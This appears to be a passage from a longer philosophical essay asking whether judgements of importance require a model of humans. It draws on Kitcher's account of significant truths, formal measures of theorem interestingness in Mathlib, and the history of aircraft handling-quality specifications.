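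## Is a scientific result important only relative to what people want to know?

Scientific results seem to depend less on their users than programs do. Jupiter's moons moved as the law of gravity describes long before anyone saw them. But truth alone doesn't make a result worth having, because most truths are dull. Magnus (2008), in *Regarding scientific significance*, imagines a research programme to find out how many times the letter "e" appears in a university library. The programme could use rigorous methods and get the correct answer, and still be a waste of time. If the law of gravity matters more than this count only because people want to know about it, a domain-restricted system may be unable to tell important results from trivia.

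### Significant truths

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that science seeks significant truths, not just truths, and that no standard of significance is independent of context. In the chapter "Organizing Inquiry", he adds that these standards also change over time, so scientists may later judge a discovery quite differently from how they judged it in advance.

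Kitcher compares science to mapmaking, and Brown (2010), in *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science*, illustrates the comparison with examples. A subway map distorts distances and leaves out most streets, which suits passengers but would mislead someone on foot. A topographic map shows every hill but is little help in changing trains. Kitcher sees "no good reason to believe" in an ideal atlas that would serve every purpose. Only the territory itself, which is not a map, contains enough information for everyone. A map is useful partly because of what it leaves out, and what it should leave out depends on what its user wants to do.

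Kitcher considers several goals that might give science a standard of its own, such as finding laws of nature or the most basic causes. He asks of each, "What would be so valuable about gaining that?" He thinks the most promising answer is that science explains things, but trivial truths explain things too. For example, the number of times "e" appears in the library explains the number displayed by a machine that has just counted them. Ranking truths by how many explanations they figure in doesn't help, because any truth figures in infinitely many.

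Magnus reaches the same conclusion more directly. If a truth is significant because it leads to other truths, those truths must already be significant, since a truth that only helps someone catalogue trivia isn't important. We still have to explain what makes them significant. If one theory implied everything that another did and more, it would be better whatever anyone wanted to know. But theories are hardly ever related in this way, just as Blackwell's theorem can't rank most pairs of latch tests.

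### Where significance comes from

Kitcher uses what he calls a significance graph to show how one question gets its significance from another. Arrows link questions, claims, techniques and equipment, and each item inherits significance from the items whose arrows point to it. Kitcher thinks items with no incoming arrows get their significance from either a practical aim or natural curiosity. Grimm (2009), in *Epistemic Normativity*, quotes a similar division by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who points out that the extinction of the dinosaurs fascinates people although knowing its cause would have no material effect on their lives.

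Magnus gives the example of early research on syphilis. The graph below extends it with questions that scientists could ask once they had found the bacterium.

- How can people stay healthy? (practical aim) → What causes syphilis?
- How can people stay healthy? (practical aim) → How can doctors treat syphilis?
- What causes syphilis? → How do cases vary with climate and season?
- How can doctors treat syphilis? → What does the bacterium need in order to grow?
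- How do single-celled organisms regulate their metabolism? (curiosity) → What does the bacterium need in order to grow?
- What does the bacterium need in order to grow? → Which nutrients keep it alive in a dish?

Researchers studied climate and season because these might give a clue to the cause of the disease. Once they had found the bacterium, they no longer needed that clue, so the question about climate and season lost its significance, though its answer was as true as before. The question about nutrients matters for both health and curiosity, so it would keep some of its significance even if doctors already had a perfect cure.

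Only the questions at the start of the graph depend directly on what people want. The arrows mostly depend on facts about bacteria and disease, such as whether knowing what the bacterium needs helps doctors kill it. A system that was given the starting questions could therefore work out much of the rest without a model of humans.

But it would often have to guess. Kitcher's graphs record the connections that scientists know about at the time. Magnus considers replacing these with the connections that really exist, so that a nineteenth-century graph would have an arrow from the nature of heredity to Gregor Mendel's peas, which few biologists then thought important. But nobody could use such a graph to plan research, since research is often done to find the arrows. A graph also doesn't show how significant each question is compared with the others.

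### The standard Kitcher gave up

Kitcher once thought that science had its own standard of importance, and Pirtle (2007), in a thesis on science policy, traces how his view changed. In *The Advancement of Science* (1993), Kitcher wrote of science's "impersonal epistemic aim of fathoming the structure of the world" and compared scientists to children working on a large jigsaw puzzle. On this view, a result was significant if it helped to organise and explain nature, whatever anyone planned to do with it.

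This view relied on Kitcher's theory that explanation is unification. *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science* (Kitcher 2013) describes the theory and why Kitcher abandoned it as a general account. A theory unifies when a small number of argument patterns yields a large and varied set of conclusions. In classical genetics, for example, biologists use the same few patterns to predict how traits will be distributed in one breeding population after another. The patterns must also be stringent, meaning that they severely limit what anyone can put into them. Without this requirement, "God wills it, so it happens" would unify everything.

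Kitcher never found an exact way to measure unification. He would have had to define stringency, count conclusions, and decide how to weigh their variety against their number. He also came to think that many good explanations don't unify anything. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright pointed out to him that her young daughter could tell that the cat was lapping up the milk, and it is hard to believe that the girl was using a unified theory.

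Kitcher thinks explanations are too varied to divide into unification for advanced theories and causes for everyday events. For example, Londoners had more boys than girls in 1700. A general argument from evolution explains this better than tracing the causes of every birth would. Parents who tend to have the rarer sex have an advantage, so the numbers of men and women should be about equal at maturity, and if more boys die in childhood, more boys have to be born. Historians explain things in other ways, sometimes by conveying what it was like to be in a battle. And many significant questions, such as which animal is the natural host of the Ebola virus, aren't about general laws.

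These are good reasons to doubt that all explanation is unification, but weaker reasons to think that unifying results matter only to people with particular interests. Kitcher still regards unification as one of several virtues of explanations, and Pirtle notes that Kitcher's 2001 book didn't reject his earlier account of how explanations improve. Kitcher argued there that this account couldn't separate significant truths from banal ones without appealing to human interests.

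### Gravity and sand

Some scientists think they can make that separation without asking what the public wants. The physicist David Goodstein, who reviewed Kitcher's book for American Scientist (2002), recalls long discussions with Richard Feynman about why some scientists kept making important discoveries while others, just as skilled, did not. Feynman decided that the successful ones chose better problems. He thought a problem was important if its solution also shed unexpected light on other problems. This criterion is close to unification, and it doesn't seem to depend on who is asking.

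Treanor quotes an example from another philosopher that contrasts deep truths, such as those of physics, with the number of grains of sand on the nearest beach. A beach 100 metres long, 20 metres wide and a metre deep would hold about 16 trillion grains if they were half a millimetre across and packed like cubes. The example is a good test of whether reach, in Feynman's sense, can explain why Newton's law of gravity is more important than the exact count.

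Simpler measures of importance, such as how many other truths a result implies or how much information it contains, can't separate important results from trivial ones. A count of grains of sand implies infinitely many other truths, since it rules out one grain more, two grains more and so on. Writing the count down takes 44 bits, whereas a yes or no to "Is there intelligent life elsewhere in the universe?", which Kitcher lists among his significant questions, takes only one.

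Reach distinguishes the two results much better. With different masses and distances, the same law of gravitation helps to predict the tides, the return of a comet and the speed a satellite needs to stay in orbit. The count of sand grains helps with almost nothing, and the next wave will make it wrong. Even a survey of coastal erosion would need only a rough estimate of the volume of sand. The law has greater reach on any sensible weighting of variety against number, so Kitcher's unsolved problem of how to weigh them hardly matters here, though it would if two results were more evenly matched.

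A defender of Kitcher can fairly ask why tides and comets are worth predicting, which raises Magnus's regress again. The best answer is that someone interested only in tides needs the law, and so does someone interested only in comets, while the count is important only to someone who wants that count. The law's importance still depends on somebody having an interest, but a very wide range of interests would be enough.

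Identifying the Ebola virus's host is a harder case for Feynman's criterion. It might shed little light on other problems, but it could help prevent an outbreak. That benefit counts towards the result's reach only if someone has already said that preventing outbreaks matters.

### Is curiosity enough?

Kitcher's account of significance depends heavily on natural curiosity, which Magnus says Kitcher leaves largely unanalysed. Magnus accepts that curiosity can make a question significant, but doubts that it can set priorities. In Kitcher's ideal, "well-ordered science", research follows the agenda citizens would choose after learning about one another's concerns and hearing from experts. Magnus objects that what people are curious about depends on the order in which they hear things, and even on whether a class comes before or after lunch. There may be no single agenda for them to choose. If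 so, a perfect human model wouldn't settle which basic research is most important either, because it would predict different choices in different circumstances.

The Carnegie Council's review of *Science, Truth, and Democracy* calls Kitcher's answer "a bit circular" because it amounts to saying that we are interested in what seems interesting to us. Brown makes a more damaging point. Kitcher dismisses laws and causes as the goal of science by asking what would be so valuable about finding them, but he can't say what is so valuable about satisfying curiosity, except that people without it seem dull. Someone who wanted to find laws could say the same. Brown's point seems right, and it weakens Kitcher's case against other standards, though it doesn't show that any of them is correct.

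Brown also doubts that people share the same curiosity. The Nobel Prize-winning microbiologist Salvador Luria, for example, confessed to "a lack of enthusiasm" for the big problems of the universe. And if curiosity were the only reason for doing basic research, practical needs would nearly always outweigh it.

Brown's alternative comes from the American pragmatists Charles Peirce and John Dewey, who thought that inquiry begins when something goes wrong in an activity. For example, a doctor prescribes the usual antibiotic, the patient doesn't recover, and the doctor has to find out why. Phrasing a sentence as a question doesn't by itself create a genuine problem. For Brown, the significance of a problem depends on how important the activity is and how badly the problem disrupts it. A slight doubt about vaccine side effects can be very significant because vaccination matters so much.

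This account gives the right answer about the beach, since not knowing the number of grains disrupts nothing. It may fit Mendel's pea experiments less well, because they turned out to be important although few biologists at the time felt they had a problem the experiments could solve. It also leaves open which activities are important. Brown replies that we can be more certain that these activities matter than of any theory about why, and adds that judging a problem takes some sympathy with the people who face it. That sympathy requires a model of what those people think and want, so if Brown is right, a domain-restricted system could measure a disruption but couldn't fully judge its importance.

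Helen Longino, another philosopher of science, objects that Kitcher's pluralism is too weak. In *Reply to Helen Longino*, Kitcher (2002) says she thinks the sciences can give contradictory accounts of the same things, each adequate by some standard. He agrees that science usually contains contradictions, such as the one between Niels Bohr's model of the atom and classical electromagnetic theory. But he holds that accurate accounts of nature are always consistent with one another, and he asks Longino for a clear counterexample. Her examples from biology don't seem to provide one, because an ant colony can be like an organism in some respects and like a group of organisms in others without contradiction.

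If Kitcher is right, people's interests affect which truths are worth seeking but not which claims are true. A system could then check a result without a model of humans, even if it couldn't determine whether the result was worth having. On Longino's view, the standards of a particular scientific community might also affect which account to accept.

Longino also asks how Kitcher's ideal could apply to privately funded research. Kitcher answers that the ideal is a reason to resist such funding, which follows the wishes of the rich. He cites the estimate that only 10% of the world's research resources go to diseases that make up 90% of the burden, and complains that more money goes into preventing hair loss than into finding a vaccine for tuberculosis. A system that inferred importance from research budgets would reproduce these priorities.

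### Which inquirers?

The conclusion that importance depends on inquirers can be read in two ways. It could mean that importance depends on particular people's projects, such as treating syphilis or crossing a city by subway. A system would then need either a model of those people or a list of their projects.

Another possibility is that a result's importance depends on traits that all inquirers share. Anything that investigates the world has limited time and memory, has to predict things it hasn't observed, and is subject to the same physical laws. A law that replaces a million measurements with one line is useful to all of them. So unification may be valuable because it helps anyone who can't remember everything, in which case its value still depends on inquirers.

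Kitcher's explanation of curiosity leaves room for both readings, since he says that some things surprise us partly because of our capacities and partly because of our cultures. *Epistemic Value. Curiosity, Knowledge and Response-Dependence* (Miščević 2016) also leaves room for both, since it proposes that a cognitive state is valuable if a "normally or ideally curious" thinker would be motivated to reach it. Normal curiosity presumably depends on the species, but an ideally curious thinker need not be human.

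Brown's account can also be extended beyond people, because Dewey described a problem as a disturbance between an organism and its surroundings, not just a feeling of doubt. Suppose a system designs alloys, and its predictions of their strength start to fail at low temperatures. These failures are a problem in the system's own work, and it could rank possible discoveries by how many failures each would correct, without using any information about what people thought of the alloys.

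Such a system would probably rate a law of physics far above a count of sand, but it would have no reason to study syphilis unless someone asked it how people can stay healthy. To find out what the bacterium needs, it would have to know some biology, which isn't a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense. It would need a human model to find out how the disease spreads, because it would have to represent what people do.

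It is hard to test how far different kinds of inquirer would agree about which results are important. A language model whose judgments match scientists' is poor evidence, because it was trained on what scientists wrote. An inquirer with a much larger memory than ours might also value space-saving formulas less. Pure mathematics is the most favorable case for the second reading, because few theorems affect anyone's health and researchers can at least measure how far mathematicians agree about which ones matter.

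## Do formal measures pick out the theorems mathematicians value?

Mathematics is the best place to test whether a measure defined without reference to people can match their judgement. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, needs the statement and the proof as code, so other programs can measure their length and identify the earlier results they rely on. Mathlib, the main shared library for the proof assistant Lean, contains more than 200,000 theorems, and its contributors list the main results at the top of many files. Anyone who proposes a formal measure of importance can check it against those lists.

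### Compression

Only a tiny part of what follows from the axioms is mathematics anybody would want to read. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, argue that this part stands out because definitions and earlier theorems shorten it so much. Their simplest example is the ordinary way of writing numbers. With only a symbol for one, writing 999 takes 999 symbols. With extra symbols for ten, a hundred and every higher power of ten, it takes 27: nine hundreds, nine tens and nine ones. A length of *s* symbols is enough to write every number up to about 10^(*s*/9), so nine more symbols extend the range tenfold.

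Abbreviations work so well for numbers because the order of the ones that make up a number doesn't matter. In a string of letters the order does matter, so there are far more different strings to abbreviate. Aksenov and colleagues prove that unless the list of abbreviations is enormous, there are always long strings it can't shorten by more than a fixed factor.

To find out which case Mathlib resembles, they measured its roughly 460,000 entries, which include definitions as well as theorems, in three ways.

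- *Wrapped length* is the number of words and symbols in the entry as it stands.
- *Unwrapped length* is the number of basic symbols that remain after replacing every definition and earlier result with its contents, again and again, until only basic symbols are left.
- *Depth* is how many rounds of replacement this takes.

Suppose a definition consists of three basic symbols, a lemma uses the definition four times, and a theorem uses the lemma twice and the definition once. The lemma unwraps to 4 × 3 = 12 symbols and the theorem to 2 × 12 + 3 = 27. The theorem has a depth of three.

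In Mathlib, unwrapped length roughly doubles with each level of depth, and one entry in algebraic geometry unwraps to about 10^104 basic symbols. But the median wrapped length stays between about 50 and 120 at almost every depth up to 300. Powers of ten behave similarly, since each is ten copies of the one before, however large it is.

Worthless theorems can produce the same pattern. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, describe a deliberately silly way of generating theorems: join proven statements in pairs with "and", then join the results in pairs, and so on. Three statements give 9 pairs, then 81, then 6,561, then more than 43 million. If each result were named, every new entry would consist of two names and an "and", but its length when written out in full would slightly more than double at each level, reaching about 4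 × 10^90 symbols at a depth of 300. A library of these theorems would look a lot like Mathlib on all three measures. Compressibility may therefore be necessary for mathematics to be interesting, but it isn't sufficient.

### Scoring single theorems

Aksenov and colleagues also suggest two scores for individual entries:

- reductive compression = unwrapped length ÷ wrapped length
- deductive compression = length of the proof ÷ length of the statement, both as written

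The first measure is high when definitions save a lot of writing. The second is high when a short statement has a long proof, as Fermat's Last Theorem presumably does.

Both measures give high scores to some theorems of little interest. Mathlib has an entry called "infinitesimal_zero", a special case of a more complex result. Its 8 words and symbols unwrap to 3.6 × 10^31, which gives it a reductive compression of about 4.5 × 10^30. For deductive compression, Aksenov and colleagues themselves mention the theorem that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than *k* symbols. A few symbols can describe a gigantic *k*, but the length of the shortest proof grows at least as fast as the square root of *k*, so the score can be arbitrarily high. There is one such theorem for every *k*, and few mathematicians would care about any particular one.

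Their remedy is a version of PageRank. Imagine a reader who wanders through the library, moving from entry *u* to entry *v* with probability

P(*u* → *v*) = α × *w*(*u*, *v*)/*W*(*u*) + (1 − α) × *J*(*v*)/*Z*.

Here *w*(*u*, *v*) is the number of times *u* mentions *v*, *W*(*u*) is the number of mentions of any entry in *u*, *J* is a weighted average of the two compression scores, and *Z* is the total of *J* over the library. With probability α the reader follows a reference, and otherwise jumps to an entry, most often one that compresses well. An entry's score is the share of time the reader spends there, so results that support many well-compressed results score highly. Someone still has to choose α and the weights in *J*. Aksenov and colleagues say a systematic comparison of such measures with human judgements of interest "remains to be done".

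Bengio and Whitammer (2024), in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, suggest judging a theorem by what it does for the rest of mathematics. They count a collection of theorems as good if it is short and many provable statements follow from it in a few steps. A new theorem is useful if it improves the collection. An ugly variant of a known theorem gets no credit, because it lengthens the collection without making any new statements easy to derive. The idea resembles the theory of unification that Kitcher gave up, but with measurements in bits. Its aim is a score that needs no human labels.

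The phrase "many provable statements" causes difficulty because joining provable statements with "and" produces more provable statements, which soon outnumber all the others. Somebody therefore has to decide which statements count. For a related measure, how well a learner can guess whether a statement is provable, Bengio and Whitammer suggest testing on a part of Mathlib that the learner hasn't seen, or on statements chosen for their teaching value. Both choices are sensible, but people compiled both collections. Bengio and Whitammer leave applications for later work, although they accept that applications give people other reasons to like a theorem.

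### Searching for a measure

*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) uses a computer search to find a measure of interestingness instead of designing one by hand. The paper's system, FERMAT, starts with a few definitions and builds new ones by fixed rules. For example, one rule turns "*x* × *z* = *y*" into "there is a *z* such that *x* × *z* = *y*", meaning that *x* divides *y*. Other rules count, negate or combine, and some produce conjectures, which an automatic prover tries to settle.

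The number of possible steps soon becomes unmanageable, so FERMAT uses a short program, the interest measure, to choose which concepts to develop. To improve this program, the researchers had a language model repeatedly write variations on the most successful versions. In their main method, EvoAbstract, the language model also saved useful pieces of code for later versions.

The measures can use facts such as how many examples a concept has and how many steps it took to build, none of which concerns people. But FERMAT earned a point only when it produced an item on a fixed list, which for number theory had 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook. In one-minute runs starting from basic arithmetic, it found an average of 4.4 of these when it chose its steps at random and 8.6 when it preferred concepts that took few steps to build. With the best evolved measures,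 it found about 22 without the saved pieces and 24 with them, though the second figure varied a lot between attempts.

This is real progress, because the winning measures have to guide FERMAT towards the textbook's concepts using general features, without access to the next item on the list. But they won because they led to those concepts, and a list of concepts that nobody cared about might well have favoured different measures. The experiment therefore shows that a search can find a formal measure that fits human taste fairly well, but not that a system would arrive at the same taste by itself.

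### What mathematicians single out

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, made a comparison close to the one that Aksenov and colleagues said was missing. Gangloff relied on mathematicians' existing work rather than a survey, and looked at three groups of theorems they had singled out among the 237,115 hand-written ones in Mathlib.

- *Marked* theorems are the 3,205 that the documentation of a file gives as its main results.
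- *Listed* theorems appear on at least one of four lists that accompany Mathlib. One of these is Wiedijk's "100 theorems", a list of famous results for comparing proof assistants.
- *Named* theorems are the 1,684 whose documentation calls them by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem".

The groups hardly overlap, so each is nearly a separate test.

Gangloff then computed 15 features of each theorem that are available as soon as someone has proved it. They include the length of the statement, the number of hypotheses, the ratio of proof length to statement length, the height of the chain of earlier results below the theorem, and how evenly the proof draws on different subfields. The predicted interest of a theorem *x* is a weighted sum,

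*I*(*x*) = Σ *wₖφₖ*(*x*),

where *φₖ*(*x*) is the theorem's percentile on feature *k* among theorems in its subfield. Gangloff fitted the weights *wₖ* to one group of theorems at a time, and always tested them on files left out of the fitting.

The table gives each measure's AUROC, the probability that the measure ranks a theorem people singled out above another theorem from the same subfield. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. For comparison, Gangloff had a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, rate from 0 to 9 how significant mathematicians would consider each theorem. He gave the model each theorem's statement but not its name.

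| Measure | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length ÷ statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Height of the chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| How much later theorems use it | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model's rating | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All 15 features and the rating | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The features in the first two rows are closely related to deductive compression and depth, and both perform well above chance, so the advocates of compression are partly right. But no single feature performs as well as all 15 together.

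Later use is the weakest predictor, and adding it to the other features changes the AUROC by at most 0.003. This counts against Bengio and Whitammer's proposed shortcut of estimating a theorem's value from how, and how often, other proofs use it. A routine lemma about rearranging a sum may appear in hundreds of proofs without anyone finding it interesting. Gangloff's measures of later use included ordinary PageRank but not the version that favours well-compressed results, which might do better.

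With access to the proofs as well, the language model did about as well as the features on marked and named theorems, and 0.045 better on listed ones. Gangloff attributes this to the model's information about the canon, the results that people teach and survey as landmarks. Which results belong to the canon is a fact about mathematicians that can't be found by measuring the theorems.

An AUROC of 0.783 is good for such a simple formula, but it means that, on average, about 22% of the ordinary theorems in a subfield rank above a marked one. In a subfield with 10,000 ordinary theorems, that is nearly 2,200. The formula could help a system discard dull results, but it couldn't reliably choose the ten best.

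### How far mathematicians agree

Gangloff also fitted a single set of weights to all three groups at once, and asked how much of each group's signal it kept. With *w*₀ for the shared weights and *w* for the group's own, the answer is

(AUROC(*w*₀) − 0.5) / (AUROC(*w*) − 0.5).

This ratio is 0.258/0.283, or 91%, for marked theorems, 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named ones. The shared weights give higher scores to theorems that have long proofs relative to their statements, build on a long chain of earlier results from several subfields, and have explicit hypotheses.

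These percentages are slightly inflated because each group's own choices helped set the shared weights. In a stricter test, weights fitted only to named theorems had an AUROC of 0.706 on marked ones, which keeps about 73% of the signal, so people who name theorems and people who document files still agree a lot.

Giving each subfield, such as algebra or probability, its own weights made the predictions no better, and for marked theorems clearly worse. Individual authors did depart from the shared weights, though only slightly. Gangloff split each author's papers into two halves and found similar departures in both.

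The shared weights also work to some extent in Metamath and HOL Light, two proof assistants with different logics and contributors. Gangloff refitted the weights in Mathlib on the five features that all three libraries have, then applied them unchanged to the other two.

| Theorems singled out | Weights from Mathlib | Library's own weights, same features |
|---|---|---|
| Metamath, "100 theorems" | 0.769 | 0.778 |
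| Metamath, named after a person | 0.672 | 0.654 |
| Metamath, other names | 0.416 | 0.583 |
| HOL Light, "100 theorems" | 0.686 | 0.739 |
| HOL Light, named after a person | 0.749 | 0.715 |
| HOL Light, other names | 0.536 | 0.741 |

The weights from Mathlib fail to transfer to the theorems in the rows for other names. In Metamath these are mostly elementary laws, such as the commutative law, and the weights rank them below ordinary theorems.

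Gangloff concludes that the part that transfers is "more objective" than agreement within one library could show. That seems too generous, because the "100 theorems" are the same list in all three libraries and Sylow's theorems have the same name everywhere. These results show that the features measure much the same thing in different logics, but not that separate communities independently made similar choices.

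### Ordinary papers, close variants and definitions

The features do much worse outside formal libraries. Gangloff collected 20,144 ordinary papers from 2010 to 2018 and tried to predict which results appeared in their introductions. Features of the statement alone reached 0.529, barely above chance. Features of the proof reached 0.626, and the language model reached 0.669. The test is harder because it compares a paper's main theorem with its other theorems and propositions, not with every small lemma in a subfield. Written proofs also leave most of their dependencies unstated.

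Both the features, some of which rely on language models, and the rating did better on papers posted after the language models involved were released, so memory of famous papers doesn't explain these scores. When Gangloff fitted the weights to Mathlib's lists as they stood on a past date, the features also predicted which theorems curators would add later, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.85.

The features come closest to failing completely when used to choose between versions of the same theorem. For example, the square of any odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. It is also true that the square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and that the square of any odd multiple of 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8, but a textbook would normally give the first version. Gangloff had a language model write variants like these for 1,467 theorems that people had singled out,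 and kept those that an automatic prover could prove.

The features picked out the original quite well, but mostly because they included how predictable the statement was from the text before it in the file, which authors write to lead up to the theorem. Without this clue, the features ranked the original first in 33% of cases, compared with 21% for a random guess. Even that small advantage mostly disappeared on types of variant that Gangloff had left out of the fitting. A system that generates its own theorems has to make this choice all the time, without any human-written text leading up to them.

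For the definitions that Mathlib's files mark as important, the features reach only 0.609, while later use reaches 0.677. Weights fitted to theorems are almost useless for definitions, at 0.522. A definition seems to matter because of the theorems it makes possible, and those don't exist yet when somebody proposes it.

An experiment outside mathematics suggests why a theorem's value is hard to put into a formula. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, asked people to build a series of patterns from a few simple shapes, letting them save any pattern for later use. When groups of tasks shared a hidden component, the patterns people saved shortened the solutions to the whole series more than those chosen by a program that only tried to shorten past solutions. A saved pattern's usefulness depended on the tasks still to come,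 which the researchers had chosen. In mathematics, it is mostly mathematicians who decide which problems come next.

### Features without people, weights from people

A program can measure the height of a chain of lemmas without any information about people, but Gangloff used human choices to obtain the weight that makes tall chains count as good. Such features describe theorems, and the preference among them comes from the weights. If someone reversed the sign of every weight, the same 15 features would rank the dullest lemmas highest.

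Even the features contain more human judgement than their definitions suggest. Several, such as the improbability of a statement, depend on language models trained on human writing. The subfields are folders into which people sorted the library. The height of the chain may also reflect human judgement, because someone formalising a famous theorem first writes the lemmas it needs. The theorem may therefore sit on a tall chain because somebody already wanted it, and the feature would then partly record the choice it is supposed to predict. When Gangloff compared singled-out theorems with ordinary lemmas from the same files, mostly of similar size, the features correctly identified the singled-out theorem in only about 60% of pairs.

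Kumar and Garrabrant's definition of a human model, read strictly, covers the weights, since a formula that predicts which theorems mathematicians will single out represents, on a very small scale, what people approve of. But these 15 numbers would be of little use for manipulating anyone, because they show at most that mathematicians like a few things such as short statements with long proofs. The language model's rating is much riskier in this respect, since it comes from a broad model of what people write.

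### What would show independence

Agreement among mathematicians doesn't show that a standard is independent of them, because they share an education and a canon. Gangloff accepts this and calls objectivity "out of reach", since the comparison can only include humans doing mathematics today. Researchers may be able to get closer to it by using human choices only to check a measure, not to fit it.

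Researchers could start a system with axioms and rules of proof but no human mathematics. The system would set its own weights so that, within a limited memory, the theorems it kept shortened its later proofs as much as possible. The researchers would fix those weights before comparing them with any human choice. If the weights then ranked Mathlib's marked, listed and named theorems almost as well as Gangloff's do, any inquirer with a limited memory would probably have reason to share mathematicians' preferences. If they did no better than chance, those preferences would look much more like a habit particular to humans.

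The system should also build its own library, since Mathlib's chains of lemmas reflect what people wanted to prove. Barkeshli and colleagues compare the history of mathematics to evolution, in which natural laws limit what can happen but many features depend on chance. Researchers would need many runs to find out whether prime numbers and groups turn up as reliably as eyes, which evolved many times. They would also need to try more than one set of axioms and rules, because Barkeshli and colleagues warn that even the broad shape of the network of proofs may depend on that choice.

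FERMAT could be used for a small version of this experiment. The researchers would reward its measures for shortening later proofs, and count how many of the textbook's concepts had been found only at the end. They would also have to replace the language model that writes the measures, because its training data covers prime numbers. A search using the new measures would have to find clearly more than the four or five of the 180 items that random choice finds.

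## Can a specification stand in for a model of the user?

Gangloff needed human choices to set the weights of his formula, but a program can apply the finished formula without consulting anyone. Engineers have long divided their work in a similar way. Some find out what people need and turn it into numbers, and others design to those numbers without meeting the people. The third premise of the objection is that a system must model whatever a relational property relates to, which suggests that this division shouldn't work. Ease of flying is a good test case because it relates an aircraft to a pilot, and engineers spent decades trying to write it down as a set of measurements.

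### From pilots' opinions to pounds per g

In 1908 the US Army issued a one-page specification for an aircraft from the Wright brothers. It required a machine simple enough for "an intelligent man to become proficient in its use" within a reasonable time. As Mitchell, Moorhouse and colleagues note in *The Evolution, Revolution, and Challenges of Handling Qualities* (2003), the Army didn't define "intelligent" or "reasonable". A designer could check the requirement only by finding a man he considered intelligent and seeing how long he took to learn to use the machine.

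For years pilots and engineers didn't agree on what to ask for in an aircraft. Invention & Technology's *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?* traces one dispute, about whether an aircraft should return to steady flight by itself after a gust. In 1921 a research engineer and a test pilot at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the forerunner of NASA, reported that pilots generally couldn't tell a stable machine from an unstable one. By 1935 almost everyone in the field thought some stability was essential. The pilots' work had changed in the meantime. Flights were longer, landings were faster, and pilots had to fly through cloud and take their hands off the controls to work the radio.

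According to Harper and Cooper's *Handling Qualities and Pilot Evaluation*, early test pilots recorded their impressions with a kneepad, a stopwatch and a spring balance to measure the force on the controls. In a NACA report of 1936, pilots still graded the "stiffness" of eight aircraft from A to D. But NACA had also developed instruments that recorded an aircraft's motion on film, so engineers could compare what pilots said with how the aircraft had moved.

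Robert Gilruth, a NACA engineer, used such comparisons to write one of the first full sets of requirements. Gilruth (1943), in *Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes*, drew on complete tests of 16 aircraft of different types. One of his most important quantities is stick force per g. A pilot who pulls back on the stick makes the aircraft's path curve, and the tighter the curve, the heavier everything on board feels. At 3 g, a person feels three times their normal weight. Stick force per g is the extra pull that each extra g requires. If *k* is this figure in pounds, the pull needed to reach a load of *n* g from level flight is

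*F* = *k*(*n* − 1).

Gilruth required *k* to be below 6 pounds for light types such as fighters, and below 50 for transports and heavy bombers. He also required that, in any aircraft, the pilot would have to pull with at least 30 pounds of force to reach the greatest load the structure was allowed to bear. For a fighter with a limit of 9 g, *k* therefore had to be at least 30/8, or 3.75 pounds.

| Stick force per g | Pull needed to reach 9 g | Result for a fighter |
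|---|---|---|
| 3 pounds | 24 pounds | Fails, because a pilot could overload the wings by accident |
| 5 pounds | 40 pounds | Passes |
| 7 pounds | 56 pounds | Fails, because the controls are too heavy |

The upper limit came from pilots, who considered anything above 6 pounds per g heavy in a fighter. Their experience also helped determine which measurements to leave out. Left alone, many aircraft slowly rise and fall. Mathematicians had worked out the theory of this motion, but Gilruth set no requirement for it because tests had shown that it did not affect how well pilots could fly.

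An engineer can calculate stick force per g from factors such as the size of the tail and the position of the centre of gravity. A program could do the same, and search for a tail that gives 5 pounds per g, without any representation of pilots. Vincenti (1990), in *What engineers know and how they know it*, dates the establishment of these specifications to 1918 to 1943, so it took a quarter of a century before designers could do this part of their work without the pilot.

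A defender of the third premise can reply, as with the key-cutting machine, that the program works toward a number and only the engineers who chose that number were pursuing ease of flying. That is fair, but it leaves the objection with a much weaker conclusion. People had to judge what makes an aircraft easy to fly, but they did it once, for many aircraft, and didn't have to put their knowledge of pilots into the program.

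### When the aircraft changed

Gilruth's limits were reliable for aircraft that resembled the ones he had tested. From the 1970s, designers put computers between the stick and the tail, and several of the new aircraft behaved dangerously in ways that neither analysis nor ground simulators had predicted. Harper and Cooper list the YF-16, YF-17, F-18 and Tornado fighters and the Space Shuttle. In each of these, the pilot and the aircraft could start to oscillate because every correction came too late and started the next swing.

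A common cause was the time the control systems took to respond. For a swing of *f* cycles per second, a delay of *τ* seconds makes the pilot's correction late by 360 × *f* × *τ* degrees, where 360 degrees is a full cycle. A delay of 0.15 seconds makes the correction only 11 degrees late if the swing takes five seconds, but 54 degrees late if it takes one second, and the pilot's own reaction time adds to that. A correction that is 180 degrees late pushes the nose the way it is already going. Harper and Cooper say that pilots hardly notice a 0.15-second delay during aggressive manoeuvres in an otherwise good aircraft, but that it causes substantial oscillation when they try to hold the nose on a chosen point.

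The older tests would have missed this. Gilruth measured stick force per g in a steady turn, when a short delay has no effect. He also required that after a pilot moved the elevator control and let go, the resulting motion should die out within one cycle. An aircraft with a delay can pass that test too, because the pilot isn't correcting the motion as it dies out. Harper and Cooper explain that the engineer normally observes the aircraft by itself, while the pilot experiences the aircraft and pilot together, so they are often talking about two different systems.

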